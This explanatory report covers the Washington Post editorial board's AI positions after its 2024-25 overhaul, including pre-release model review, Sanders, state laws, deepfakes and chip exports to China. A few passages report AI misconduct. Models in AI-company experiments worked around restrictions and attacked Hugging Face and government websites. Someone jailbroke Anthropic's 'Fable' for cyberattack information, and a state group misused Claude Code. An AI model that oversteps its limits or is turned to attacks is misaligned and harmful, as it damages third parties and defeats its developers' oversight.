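# The Washington Post Editorial Board on AI Policy

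## Who speaks for The Washington Post, and what changed in 2024 and 2025?

The Washington Post is a daily newspaper in Washington, D.C., which Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, bought from the Graham family in 2013. The Post publishes editorials, which are unsigned articles that state the newspaper's own position. Some deal with artificial intelligence (AI): whether Congress should regulate it, whether states may, what to do about deepfakes (realistic AI-made video, audio or images of real people) in election campaigns, whether American firms should sell advanced chips to China, and whether towns should welcome data centers.

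The people who decide those positions have largely changed. Between October 2024 and the summer of 2025, Bezos blocked a presidential endorsement and told the opinion section to defend two principles, the opinion editor resigned, the paper hired a new one, and many well-known columnists left. Any claim about "the Post's view" of AI therefore needs to include a date.

### Editorials, columns and op-eds

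On a 2020 page about its editorials, The Washington Post described them as the views of the paper "as an institution". An editorial board of opinion journalists decides those views through debate, taking its past positions into account. The board then had twelve members, most of whom covered a particular subject; Molly Roberts covered technology and society. About a dozen other opinion editors joined the discussions. News reporters never took part, and board members had no role in news coverage, so a Post news story about an AI bill is not evidence of the board's view of it.

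A signed column gives only the columnist's opinion, which may contradict the paper's. On October 25, 2024, the Post announced that it would not endorse a candidate for president. The same day, it published a column by Ruth Marcus, a former deputy editor of the editorial page, titled *The Post blundered by not endorsing a candidate. Especially this year*, in which she wrote, "I dissent" (Marcus, 2024).

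Guest op-eds, which are signed articles by outside writers, represent the paper's own position even less. In May 2025 the board opposed the appointment of Jeanine Pirro, a former Fox News host, as U.S. attorney in Washington. Three months later, when Pirro held the job, the Post ran an op-ed by her calling for harsher treatment of young offenders. Dan Kennedy, a journalism professor at Northeastern University, disliked the article but defended its publication because a senior official had written about a matter in the news. By Kennedy's account in *'Things happen'*, the episode is little evidence of the editorial page's position.

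The same person can write both editorials and columns, so the two are easy to confuse. When the Post hired Kate Andrews, Dominic Pino and Carine Hajjar in the fall of 2025, their jobs included writing both bylined columns and unsigned editorials, according to Media Confidential's *WaPo Adds Three Conservative Opinion Writers* (2025). A column by one of them on AI is a clue to the thinking of someone who helps write the editorials, but it does not commit the paper to that view.

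### What an owner may do

By custom, the owner of an American newspaper leaves the news pages alone but has the final say over the editorial page. Kennedy says an unsigned editorial is the voice of the institution, including its owner. Critics objected to how and when Bezos used his power to stop an editorial, but there was never much doubt that he had it.

For about a decade, Bezos seems hardly to have used his power as owner. When he bought the paper, he promised that its duty would remain to its readers "and not to the private interests of its owners". He kept Fred Hiatt, who had already run the editorial page for thirteen years. In 2022 Columbia Journalism Review reported, citing several sources, that Bezos had never shown an inclination to interfere with the Post's journalism. Robert McChesney, one of the media scholars it interviewed, thought this was because the paper's editorial line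 already suited Bezos on the issues he cared about.

No written rule required this restraint, however. The Post's published standards covered journalists' conflicts of interest at length but did not address the owner's. By contrast, the shareholders of the French newspaper Le Monde have signed a charter promising not to take part in editorial choices. The Post board's independence depended on habit and Bezos's goodwill, and he could end it without breaking any policy.

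### The overhaul

In October 2024, the board drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, and the draft went to Bezos. Semafor reported that David Shipley, the opinion editor, told board members on October 25 that it would not run. Newslaundry's *Washington Post opinions page editor quits amid Jeff Bezos revamp* (2025) cites a CNN report that Shipley was among those who had tried to change Bezos's mind. The Post presented the decision as a return to its "roots" of not endorsing presidential candidates. Axios' *Nearly a third of Washington Post's editorial board stepping down* (2024) called it a break with a decades-long tradition. Both descriptions can be true, because the Post began regularly endorsing candidates only later in its history.

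Bezos defended himself in a signed article in the Post, arguing that endorsements do not change votes but do make a newspaper look biased. He called ending them a "principled decision" but conceded that he was "not an ideal owner" when it came to the appearance of conflict. Critics suspected a favor to Donald Trump, because executives of Blue Origin, Bezos's rocket company, met Trump on the day of the announcement. A person close to Bezos told CNN, in a story carried by KEYT, that Bezos had not known of the meeting beforehand. Public evidence does not establish his motive, but the timing hurt him regardless, because the announcement came less than two weeks before the election and after the board had done its work.

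David Hoffman, Mili Mitra and Molly Roberts, three of the board's ten members, stepped down on October 28 but stayed at the paper, according to the Post's own report, *Post Editorial Board Members Step Down in Wake of Endorsement Decision* (Roig-Franzia, 2024). Roberts's departure has some bearing on AI because of the subject she had covered for the board in 2020.

Readers also cancelled digital subscriptions over the blocked endorsement. NPR's media correspondent first counted more than 200,000 cancellations. A year later Folkenflik (2025), in *'Washington Post' editorials omit a key disclosure*, put the total at more than 300,000, with another 75,000 following the later changes to the opinion pages. The Post does not publish its subscriber numbers, but press reports put them at about 2.5 million before the endorsement was blocked. The two waves together would be roughly 15 percent of that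 total, before counting any new subscribers.

The larger change came on February 26, 2025, when Bezos told the staff that the opinion section would write every day "in support and defense of two pillars: personal liberties and free markets". It would also cover other topics, but would leave viewpoints opposing those pillars for others to publish. He explained, as quoted in Poynter's *At this point, you have to ask*, that a newspaper with a local monopoly might once have owed its readers a broad range of opinion, but that the internet now provides it.

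Bezos had offered Shipley the chance to lead the new section, but only if his answer was "hell yes". Shipley resigned. Common Dreams' *What's Happened to the WaPo Opinion Page Since Bezos Took the Wheel?*, a hostile account from 2026, cites a New York Times report that when Shipley warned that the changes could drive subscribers away, Bezos replied, "I don't care." If the quotation is right, it is evidence against the simplest commercial explanation of the mandate, that Bezos wanted to attract more readers.

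The mandate covered columns as well as editorials. In March 2025, Marcus wrote a column disagreeing with the new policy. The publisher, Will Lewis, killed it, and she was told that it did not meet the "high bar" for the Post to write about itself. She resigned. Marcus (2026) recalls in *How Jeff Bezos Brought Down the Washington Post* that her October dissent had run without substantive changes. Two columns by one writer are a small sample, but the difference is hard to dismiss. Within five months, the section had stopped printing a kind of internal disagreement that it used to print. The Post's signed columns on AI after February 2025 are therefore a weaker check on its editorials than signed columns once were.

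On June 11, 2025, Lewis announced that Adam O'Neal, 33, would succeed Shipley. O'Neal was the Washington correspondent of The Economist and had written editorials for The Wall Street Journal, according to Roush (2025), in *The Economist's O'Neal to become Washington Post opinion editor*. He promised a section that would be "unapologetically patriotic" and optimistic about the country. In his first email to the opinion staff, he wrote that "simply being reconciled to these changes is not enough" and that he wanted enthusiastic people. The paper was offering buyouts at the time, and many took them. Common Dreams lists Jonathan Capehart, Dana Milbank, Catherine Rampell, Eugene Robinson and Philip Bump among those who left, though some had been thinking of leaving before O'Neal arrived. In September 2025, the Post fired columnist Karen Attiah over social media posts. Bode, Masnick and Cushing,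 in *washington post*, reported in August 2026 that the paper had been forced to rehire her.

O'Neal gave a business reason for the new direction, telling an interviewer in 2025 that the Post's readers were too much alike and that he wanted to reach people like his father, who would never have trusted the paper enough to subscribe. Mediaite's *Washington Post Opinion Editor Resigns After One Year* reports that Jeff D'Onofrio, who followed Lewis as publisher, later credited O'Neal with making the section "more balanced in perspective". Marcus, by contrast, said that editorials and columns had moved "dramatically to the right" and that no liberal columnist remained. Other critics tie the change to Bezos's investments, including those in AI and data centers.

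Most of these critics are former Post employees or writers on the left, and they have reasons to be harsh. Still, D'Onofrio's description of the section as "balanced" is hard to reconcile with a mandate that excludes opposing views. It makes more sense as a comparison with the rest of the press or with the section's own past.

The critics' account also needs a correction, because the new page was not uniformly friendly to Trump. Marcus grants that some editorials criticized him, and one in November 2025 attacked Trump's warm reception of the Saudi crown prince, whom the CIA had linked to the murder of the Post columnist Jamal Khashoggi. The two pillars also don't settle every question about AI, so the board's positions have to be found in the editorials themselves. Support for free markets is an obvious reason to oppose rules on AI developers, and taken alone it would also count against a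 ban on selling chips abroad.

### Three periods, and who sat on the board

These events divide the Post's editorials on AI into three periods.

The period before October 2024 ends with the blocked endorsement. Hiatt died in late 2021 and Shipley took over in early September 2022, nearly three months before the chatbot ChatGPT appeared, so almost all of this period's editorials on the current kind of AI date from Shipley's time. Karen Tumulty steered the board at first. Ahmed (2023) reported in *Lane, Stromberg take on new roles at WaPo Opinion* that Charles Lane and Stephen Stromberg became its joint leaders in September 2023. Both men had been on the board in 2020, when Lane covered economic policy and Stromberg covered energy and the environment. Hoffman, Roberts and Mitra were members until the end of the period. The mandate was not yet in place during these years, but Bezos had owned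 the paper since 2013 and had himself recruited Shipley, according to the NPR story that Michigan Public (2025) carried.

The transition, from October 25, 2024, to mid-July 2025, is the hardest of the three periods to interpret. Shipley stayed in charge for its first four months, with a board that had just lost three of its ten members. After he resigned, his deputy Mary Duenwald ran the section in the interim, according to a CNN story on KRDO's site. Editorials from the spring of 2025, such as the one opposing Pirro, therefore appeared under the new mandate but before the editor hired to carry it out had arrived. Stromberg has since moved to The New York Times.

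The O'Neal period begins in mid-July 2025. By July 24 he had started work and was holding office hours that staff had to sign up for, according to *The 'Purge' at The Post* (Darcy, 2025). Press accounts name only some of the people behind the editorials since then. James Hohmann was a deputy opinion editor, and Andrews, Pino and Hajjar, who reported to him, were due to start in November 2025. An editorial from August or September 2025 was therefore published under O'Neal but before the three new writers joined.

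On July 31, 2026, O'Neal told the staff that he would leave on August 31 (Katz, 2026, *Washington Post Opinion Editor Adam O'Neal to Step Down After One Year*). He cited family reasons. Sullivan, a former Post columnist, writes in *Fare thee well, Adam O'Neal* that some insiders speculated that the paper had pushed him out. Mark Lasswell became interim opinion editor. He was already at the Post in 2020, when the paper's page named him among the op-ed editors who took part in board discussions. One staff member hoped that "the bleeding will stop" if Lasswell could work without interference, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Opinion Staffers Reportedly 'Relieved' as Editor Adam O'Neal Quietly Exits*. In early September, it was still unclear who the long-term successor would be.

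Lewis resigned as publisher in February 2026, days after mass layoffs in the newsroom. D'Onofrio became acting chief executive that month, and *Washington Post Names Jeff D'Onofrio Publisher and CEO* (Chitwood, 2026) reported his permanent appointment on September 9.

The reports of these changes mention no new mandate. O'Neal's farewell memo still described the section's mission as "championing free markets and personal liberties", and Bezos still owns the paper. Editorials published since September 2026 therefore come from an interim editor who is apparently still working under the February 2025 instructions.

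## What has the board said about federal rules, state AI laws and election deepfakes?

Between April 30 and June 15, 2026, the board published at least five editorials on what governments should do about AI, and all five argued for less government involvement. O'Neal was running the opinion section at the time, so these editorials are a poor guide to what the board thought before he arrived. President Joe Biden issued his executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government in October 2023, sixteen months before Bezos's mandate. Shipley was running the section when the order came out, with a largely different staff. The board's opposition to federal review in 2026 therefore doesn't by itself show that the paper had changed its mind.

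### The May 2026 editorial on pre-release review

On May 20, 2026, the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch President Trump sign an executive order the next afternoon. The order would have set up a voluntary process for the government to examine the most advanced AI models before their release. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, reported that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Trump had just spoken with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Trump told reporters he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

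The board called this good news. Its central claim, quoted in The Glittering Eye's blog post *Who Should Regulate What?*, was that even a "supposedly voluntary" review "could have hardened into a government chokepoint on U.S. AI development". Under the draft, AI companies would have shared their strongest models with a group of national security agencies. Government and industry would also have run a joint clearinghouse to find and patch weaknesses in the country's digital infrastructure.

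The board accepted that AI poses real cybersecurity risks and that the draft dealt only with those. But in a passage quoted by the newsletter Nonzero, it said the review could easily have spread to "more nebulous 'safety' concerns favored by advocacy groups".

The draft order disclaimed the power that worried the board, stating that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models. But a president can undo such a disclaimer by signing another order, and some people close to Trump wanted mandatory approval. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, had floated a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. More than 60 Trump allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter from the conservative group Humans First asking for compulsory government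 approval. They had some public support, since polls cited by Fortune (2026) found that most Republicans were afraid of what AI would do to jobs.

In a guest op-ed that the Post ran on May 22, *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee*, Liccardo (2026) complained of "whiplash". Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, pointed out that the administration had proposed to punish states for their AI safety rules, then suggested vetting models itself, then backed off. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's model from its computers as the National Security Agency installed it. On this view, the danger comes from the executive branch's repeated policy reversals, whatever any particular order says.

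### What happened to the prediction

Trump signed a version of the order on June 2, twelve days after cancelling the ceremony. A Post news story reprinted by Jewish World Review described it as largely the same as the rejected draft, except that the government would see models up to 30 days before release instead of 90. Sacks, who had lobbied against the draft, called the shorter period "a game changer". Participation was still voluntary, as Fortune (2026) also reported. Because the order had changed so little, later events are a reasonable test of the board's prediction.

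Some supporters of regulation thought the order's voluntary review could lead to a compulsory system, as the board had thought when it read the draft. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) said that section 3(c) of the order ruled out an "FDA for AI", but argued that the same section laid the groundwork for a mandatory system. The center thought Trump had stopped too early and saw promise in that prospect, which the board considered a threat.

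On June 12, ten days after the signing, the administration sent Anthropic an export-control order barring any foreign national from using two of its models, Claude Fable and Mythos 5. Officials had learned that someone had "jailbroken" Fable, or got around its safeguards, to extract information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from everyone else, so it turned off both models worldwide, three days after they became public.

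The board attacked the decision in *How not to defend against cyberthreats* (June 15, 2026). It accused the administration of abandoning its own voluntary process "at the first sign of trouble" and reaching for "the kill switch". The board argued that AI helps attackers find software flaws but also helps defenders find and fix them, so the order had taken a tool away from defenders while attackers could turn to other models. It cited the AI Security Institute in London, which had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly as good as Anthropic's flagship at finding vulnerabilities, and added that cheaper Chinese models were improving. It also blamed Anthropic for marketing its models as game-changing and then acting surprised when officials believed it.

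The comparison with GPT-5.5 is a good argument against punishing one company, but a weaker one against rules, because rules that applied equally to every developer wouldn't single one out either. The comparison is also about how well the models find flaws, whereas the officials complained about how easily someone had got past Fable's safeguards. A model can be easier to misuse than its rival without being more capable. The editorial doesn't propose a procedure for handling such a case.

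The government quickly got the chokepoint the board had warned about in May, but the voluntary review did not become mandatory in those ten days. Officials instead used export controls, which they could have used even if Trump had never signed the order. The June crackdown is therefore better evidence for distrusting this administration than for objecting to the framework. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* supports that reading, arguing that the June order continued Trump's habit of governing through broad executive discretion.

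Later events fit the board's warning better. Anthropic's models came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. This was not an order, but OpenAI had good reason to agree after seeing Anthropic lose two products in one evening. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, described the result as licensing in practice, even though the order disclaimed licensing.

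Outsiders can't easily check how voluntary the process is, either. Techdirt, citing Axios, reported that the White House did not plan to publish the framework it had outlined to AI companies.

There is less evidence for the board's other fear, that review would spread from cybersecurity to vaguer notions of safety. The June 12 order was about cyberattacks, the one risk the board had conceded was real.

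The prediction was fairly accurate about the outcome but not about how it came about, which matters for policy. Scrapping the voluntary framework is the remedy if the framework caused the problem. But if the cause was officials with wide powers and no fixed procedure, scrapping it would leave those powers in place, and a law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might restrain the officials better.

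### The case for review

The Washington Post concluded in its June 15 editorial that the only answer to dangerous AI is "more of it in the right hands", but by the autumn it was less clear who that meant.

MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, describe experiments over the summer in which AI companies' own models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and government websites in Australia and the United States. They cite a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which experiments had gone wrong. Two days later, Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. In most of the cases it describes, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access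 for all its internal evaluations.

These incidents count against the distinction the board drew in May between real cybersecurity risks and "nebulous" safety concerns. The damage came from cyberattacks that required no hostile hacker. According to MacCarthy and Beier, the cause was that nobody yet knows how to make models reliably do what their developers intend, which is the kind of problem safety advocates had been warning about.

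But they do not justify the June order. The models were still in development and testing, so a government review in the 30 days before release would have come too late. MacCarthy and Beier therefore want legal rules for the development process, a much larger intervention than the one the board opposed. A reader who shares the board's distrust of officials could fairly ask whether the people who handled the June 12 order should supervise laboratories.

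Nonzero raises a different objection to review, one that readers might have expected from an editorial page devoted to personal liberties. Early access to unreleased models would give the administration very powerful tools for hacking and persuasion, which it might use against another country's power grid or to flood social media with persuasive bots before an American election. Nonzero admits that these examples are fanciful, and it still favors oversight because leaving AI alone could also end in catastrophe, for instance if a model helped someone start a pandemic. The passages it quotes from the board's editorial are about bureaucracy and America's competitive edge, not government abuse of the models.

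All these incidents became public after June 15, so the board could not have been responding to them in its May or June editorials.

### Slowing AI down, owning it, or copying Europe

The board was much harsher toward people who wanted to slow AI down. On April 29, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, held an event at the Capitol with American and Chinese AI scientists. He urged the two countries to cooperate on regulation and warned that continued competition could lead humanity to "lose control" of AI, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*.

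An editorial the next day, which Common Dreams quotes at length, said Sanders was as naive as he had been during the Cold War and brought up his dealings with the Soviets, the Sandinistas and Fidel Castro. The board said he had invited two Chinese academics to urge Americans to "slow-roll our pursuit" of AI, and that a slowdown was of course what Beijing wanted.

Most of this is about Sanders, and very little is about AI. The remark about Beijing has force if the United States slows down alone, but Sanders was asking for cooperation. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, which his office issued on May 11, he asked that top scientists share technical information and agree on "AI redlines" for dangerous behavior. The board could have replied that the United States might have no way to verify that China was keeping to such a deal, or that academics on a stage can't commit the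 Chinese government to anything, but neither of these serious objections appears in the quoted passages. Sanders also welcomed the news that Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping planned to discuss AI risks that same week, so by then old socialists were not the only people willing to talk to China about AI.

Common Dreams also overreaches by presenting the editorial as an attack on data center skeptics, although the sentences it quotes are about slowing AI development.

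The worry about China also appeared outside the board's editorials. In September, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026), a Post news explainer, listed it as the main argument against regulation.

Sanders returned in June with a bill for the government to own 50 percent of AI companies. The Washington Post's *Government ownership is a path to poverty* (2026) argued in reply that investors put money into American companies because they trust the government not to seize them. The board added that anyone can already buy shares in firms such as Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, and that today's leaders may fade as the computer makers Wang Laboratories and Commodore did. It also said people can benefit from AI without owning stock, as when AI helps find a patient's cancer earlier.

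The point about shares is the weakest, since shares help only people with money to invest. But the board did apply its principle to both parties. It noted that under Trump the government had taken or was planning to take stakes in 22 corporations, and said the effect was the same whether a politician called it an investment or a tax.

Eleven days later, in *Why Europe won't have the new Siri* (2026), the board cited the European Union as a warning to Americans who want more regulation. Apple had announced that its new AI assistant would not launch in the EU that fall. The Digital Markets Act, a European competition law, would require Apple to give rival AI agents the same access to a user's messages and files from the first day. Apple said it had proposed a security layer and a gradual rollout, and that the European Commission had refused. The board relied on Apple's account of that refusal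 and conceded that nothing in the law forbids the launch.

Its better evidence concerns the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. In the year after that law took effect in 2018, venture investment in European start-ups fell by roughly a quarter relative to America. A worldwide slump is an unlikely explanation, since it would have affected America too, but there could have been other causes within Europe. The board added that compliance costs had stifled small firms while American giants with large legal teams grew stronger. This harm from regulation is real, and AI rules could repeat it. But the American dispute over review was about whether a model can help with cyberattacks or ignore its developer's instructions, and neither European law addresses that.

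### State AI laws

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so states have written their own. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending.

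Opponents of these laws want preemption, meaning federal law would override them. A proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws failed in the Senate in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a national standard in a published framework.

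No unsigned Post editorial on federal AI rules, state AI laws or election deepfakes has been found, so the board's position on them is unknown. The Post has run guest op-eds that discuss preemption, including one in which Liccardo criticizes the administration for proposing to penalize states "without any federal substitute". Bloomberg's editorial board, by contrast, has endorsed a single national rule book. The Post's board may have published editorials on these subjects that haven't been found, because the paper's archive is behind a paywall and other outlets reprint only some of its editorials.

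Any guess about the board's position on federal preemption of state AI laws could be wrong, because its other views conflict on the question. Its complaint about compliance costs in Europe sounds like the usual argument against making companies follow fifty sets of rules. But its fear of a federal chokepoint suggests it might oppose preemption, which would concentrate power over AI in Washington. The opinion section also had a different head at the time of the SB 1047 veto, the Senate vote and the December order, so even if editorials on all three were found, they would not necessarily express one continuous view.

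### Deepfakes

The board wrote about deepfakes years before chatbots made AI a major political subject. On January 8, 2019, the Minneapolis Star Tribune reprinted part of a Post editorial under the title *The 'deepfake' threat is coming to a computer screen near you*. Hiatt ran the Post's editorial page then.

The editorial began with the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had told a Post reporter about the fake pornographic videos people were making with celebrities' faces. The board then wrote that a foreign adversary could try to sway an election by planting a doctored clip of a politician committing a gaffe, and that a convincing fake could confuse officers on a battlefield. It also saw that deepfakes could do harm without fooling anyone, because people who know video can be faked have a reason to doubt honest reporting. The board seemed most frightened by how easy the technique had become.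 A person with no special skill could feed enough photographs into ready-made software and get a lifelike result.

In the reprinted text, the board recommends no law, no labelling rule and no duty for social media companies. It writes that societies are ill-equipped for the problem and "will have to start thinking hard". The Star Tribune presented its text as an extract, so the original may have gone further. But the reprint shows only that the board was alarmed, so it would be a mistake to say that the board supported regulation in 2019 and later changed sides.

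Texas and California passed the first state laws against election deepfakes later in 2019, after the editorial was published, and many other states followed. Such laws can conflict with free speech, because a ban broad enough to cover a fraudulent video may also cover a parody. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law for that reason. Neither the 2019 editorial nor Bezos's mandate shows whether the board came to support such bans, oppose them or take no position. The mandate's "personal liberties" could mean the freedom to publish a satirical fake, or equally a person's right not to be shown saying things they never said.

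## What is the board's position on selling AI chips to China?

The board wants less government control over AI at home, but it is more sympathetic to limits on what American companies sell to China. In two editorials on chip exports, from August and December 2025, it took the security case against such sales seriously but did not call for a ban. It was much surer that Trump should not let companies buy permission to export.

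### What the controls restrict

Large AI models need huge numbers of specialized chips, and American companies, especially Nvidia, design the best ones. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration barred Nvidia and its rival AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, called the move a landmark in US-China relations. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the limits. In January 2025 the departing administration added a worldwide licensing system meant to keep China from getting American technology through third countries, according to Axios (2025).

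Trump's policy moved back and forth. His administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, promised in July to allow them again, and in August agreed to license them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December he said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a more powerful chip, if the government got 25 percent. The Commerce Department still decides on each license separately, so officials can still block sales despite the December decision.

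### The December 2025 editorial

The Washington Post responded the same week with an editorial that the Mining Journal, a Michigan newspaper, reprinted under a headline about Trump's "incoherent trade policy". The board wrote that the United States leads in AI, but that selling advanced chips to China could let it catch up. It also noted that the United States has imported more than it exported every year since 1976. Trump had declared the trade deficit an extraordinary threat to national security but dismissed concerns about the chip sales. The board argued that, on security grounds, there is "indisputably a stronger case" for blocking those sales than for taxing Canadian car parts, South Korean dishwashers or Swiss medicines.

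The board says China has more electrical power, more engineers and a stronger defense industry, so America's lead rests on compute, the computing power available for training and running AI models. China can't make enough AI chips for itself because Western governments restrict sales of the best lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The board cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, that selling H200s to China would cut the American advantage in compute in 2026 from around tenfold to fivefold.

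A change that large depends on how many chips China gets, and the board gives no number. It does concede that Beijing might limit purchases to help Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. In January 2026, Chinese customs officials told shipping agents that H200s were "not permitted" to enter the country, according to CSIS's *Export Controls*. Beijing later allowed a handful of firms to import some. As of July, no sales had gone through, according to *Editorial roundup*, a reprint of a New York Times editorial. The estimate may still be a fair guide to what is at stake, but H200 sales had not reduced America's lead by then.

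The board also cites a smuggling case. Hours before Trump's announcement, the Justice Department said it had shut down a network that tried to smuggle more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, including H200s, to China. A federal prosecutor called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". The timing was embarrassing for Trump, because his own prosecutors were treating exports that he was about to allow as a danger. The case is more mixed as evidence about policy. It shows that Chinese buyers wanted the chips badly enough to break the law, but also that a ban needs a lot of policing, and the board makes no proposal for that.

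The board also objects that the Constitution forbids the 25 percent charge. Tax Notes, discussing the earlier 15 percent deal on its podcast, identified the relevant clause as Article I, section 9, clause 5, which bans taxes on exports. The Tax Policy Center thought that deal amounted to an export tax, although neither the companies nor the government used the term. The administration has since found a formal way around the problem. According to CSIS, H200s travel from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects the 25 percent as a tariff, and then on to China. Because a tariff taxes imports rather than exports, the board's objection is weaker now than when it was written. A court might still treat the charge as an export tax, but someone would have to sue, and the board observed in August that the chip companies had no reason to.

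### How far the board commits itself

The December editorial never says that Congress or the president should block the H200. Its firmest claim is a comparison between blocking the chips and Trump's tariffs. A reader could accept the whole editorial and still conclude that both policies are mistaken, and that Trump should drop the tariffs and allow the chip sales.

The board leans cautiously against selling AI chips to China. It reports that hawks in Congress compare selling China last-generation chips to selling it older fighter jets, and comments that they "may not be wrong". It also allows that "perhaps" Biden's controls were bad policy, since experts have been wrong before. It leans against the sales mainly because it distrusts Trump's motives. He wanted to placate Xi Jinping, who had threatened to cut off rare-earth minerals, and he got on well with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.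 Those are reasons to doubt that Trump weighed the risk properly, but they don't show how large the risk is.

The board's conclusion is about protectionism more than chips. It writes that protectionists imagine officials devoted to the national interest, but that the most protectionist president in a century taxed toys, food and clothing in the name of security while going out of his way to let high-end technology reach China. The board takes this as evidence against protectionism itself, writing that "at some point, it's the theory that's wrong."

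That ending is awkward for the security argument, because export controls also rely on officials to decide which goods are dangerous, and it's not obvious why officials who can't judge dishwashers should judge chips. The board could answer that a rule covering a few chips leaves much less room for abuse than a power to tax every import, but it doesn't. Six months later, officials used export controls against Anthropic's models, and the board condemned the move.

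### Why a free-market page makes an exception

The section has a free-market mandate, but the usual case for free trade depends on the buyer and seller bearing most of the consequences. If Nvidia's chips help the Chinese military, they endanger people who had no part in the deal. To make this point, the board writes that even committed free traders don't want to sell missiles to America's enemies.

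Chips are harder to classify than missiles because most of their uses are civilian. Defenders of Trump's decision said that the Chinese military wouldn't use the H200 because Beijing distrusts American technology. The board reasonably replied that it is very difficult to trace what happens to technology inside China. It also cited Anthropic's report that a Chinese state-sponsored group had manipulated the company's Claude Code tool to carry out cyberattacks. This is good evidence of hostile intent but a poor argument for banning chip exports, since a ban would not have stopped the group from misusing an American company's software.

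Free-market reasoning can also lead to the opposite recommendation. In the CSIS commentary on export controls, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell accepts that Biden's controls began with a narrow security purpose but argues against expanding them, because governments have since used them to raise revenue and gain leverage in negotiations. The board complains of the same abuses but differs from Howell in how much it worries about the chips themselves.

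### Would sales keep China dependent?

The main argument for selling is that American chips keep China tied to American technology. Fortune (2025) quotes Huang as saying that about half the world's AI researchers are in China and that it would be a mistake not to have them build on American technology. He complained that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Huang has a financial interest in selling, but people without one make a similar case.

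Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a chip shortage makes it more profitable for Chinese companies to develop their own. Huawei already sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If its data-center chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's, customers there would have a reason to buy everything from Huawei, and America could lose the world market as well as China's. Brookings therefore recommends selling China highly capable chips, but not the best ones.

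The New York Times replies that China already has all the motivation it needs but lacks the technical ability. The paper quotes Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, as saying that money had never been the problem but bans on advanced chips were. Though its December editorial doesn't take up the dependence argument, the Post's point about lithography machines supports this reply. If Chinese factories can't get the machines, extra investment will buy fewer good chips, at least for some years.

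Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin, excerpted in The Flip Side's *AI Chips and China* (2025), raise a historical objection. They recall that the telecom companies Nortel and Lucent hoped to keep China "addicted" to Western technology, but Huawei learned from them, displaced them in China and then beat them elsewhere. The parallel is suggestive at best, because Nortel had other troubles, including an accounting scandal.

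The disagreement is over whether Beijing would work less hard to develop its own chips if it could buy American ones. The evidence so far suggests it wouldn't. Soon after Trump approved H20 sales in 2025, Chinese officials summoned Nvidia for questioning about the chips' safety. When he approved the H200, they told companies to stop ordering it. Beijing is turning away foreign chips to protect its own manufacturers, so it isn't becoming dependent on American supply.

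But Beijing's reluctance is a problem for the hawks too, because China did not rush to buy the chips they thought were dangerous to sell it. The New York Times suspects Beijing was holding out for Nvidia's top chips. Howell thinks Beijing believes domestic chips would make it more secure. If he is right, the H200 decision mattered less than either side thought.

### The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times

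The Wall Street Journal's editorial page also favors free markets, but its board was blunter than the Post's about selling the H200 to China. Raw Story quotes it as saying, "The Indians struck a better deal when they sold Manhattan to the Dutch." The Journal said that Chinese AI chips were up to two years behind Nvidia's and that China might eventually copy the technology. It also raised a different constitutional objection from the Post's, that the power to tax belongs to Congress.

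The Journal also argued that chips sold to China are unavailable to American companies, including start-ups, an economic point the Post's editorial did not make. (Amazon is a large buyer of AI chips.) Howell replies that making fewer H200s would not yield more Vera Rubins, Nvidia's newest line for American customers, because the two use different manufacturing processes, packaging and memory. His reply is less convincing for American start-ups that would be glad to have H200s.

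The New York Times was the most specific of the three papers. In July 2026 it urged regulators to refuse H200 licenses unless they became confident that the chips would not strengthen Chinese AI, keep the ban on Nvidia's better Blackwell chips, and extend that ban to the Rubin generation. It also asked for more staff to track chips and an end to loopholes such as Chinese use of data centers in Malaysia and Singapore. A Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, had just given the paper a new reason for concern by matching Anthropic's best public model in some respects, and the White House science adviser accused the company of illicitly using Nvidia technology in Thailand.

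The free-market Post and the more liberal Times therefore have similar worries about China, but the Times proposed a policy program to address them, while the Post used them mainly to argue against tariffs.

### Before and after the overhaul

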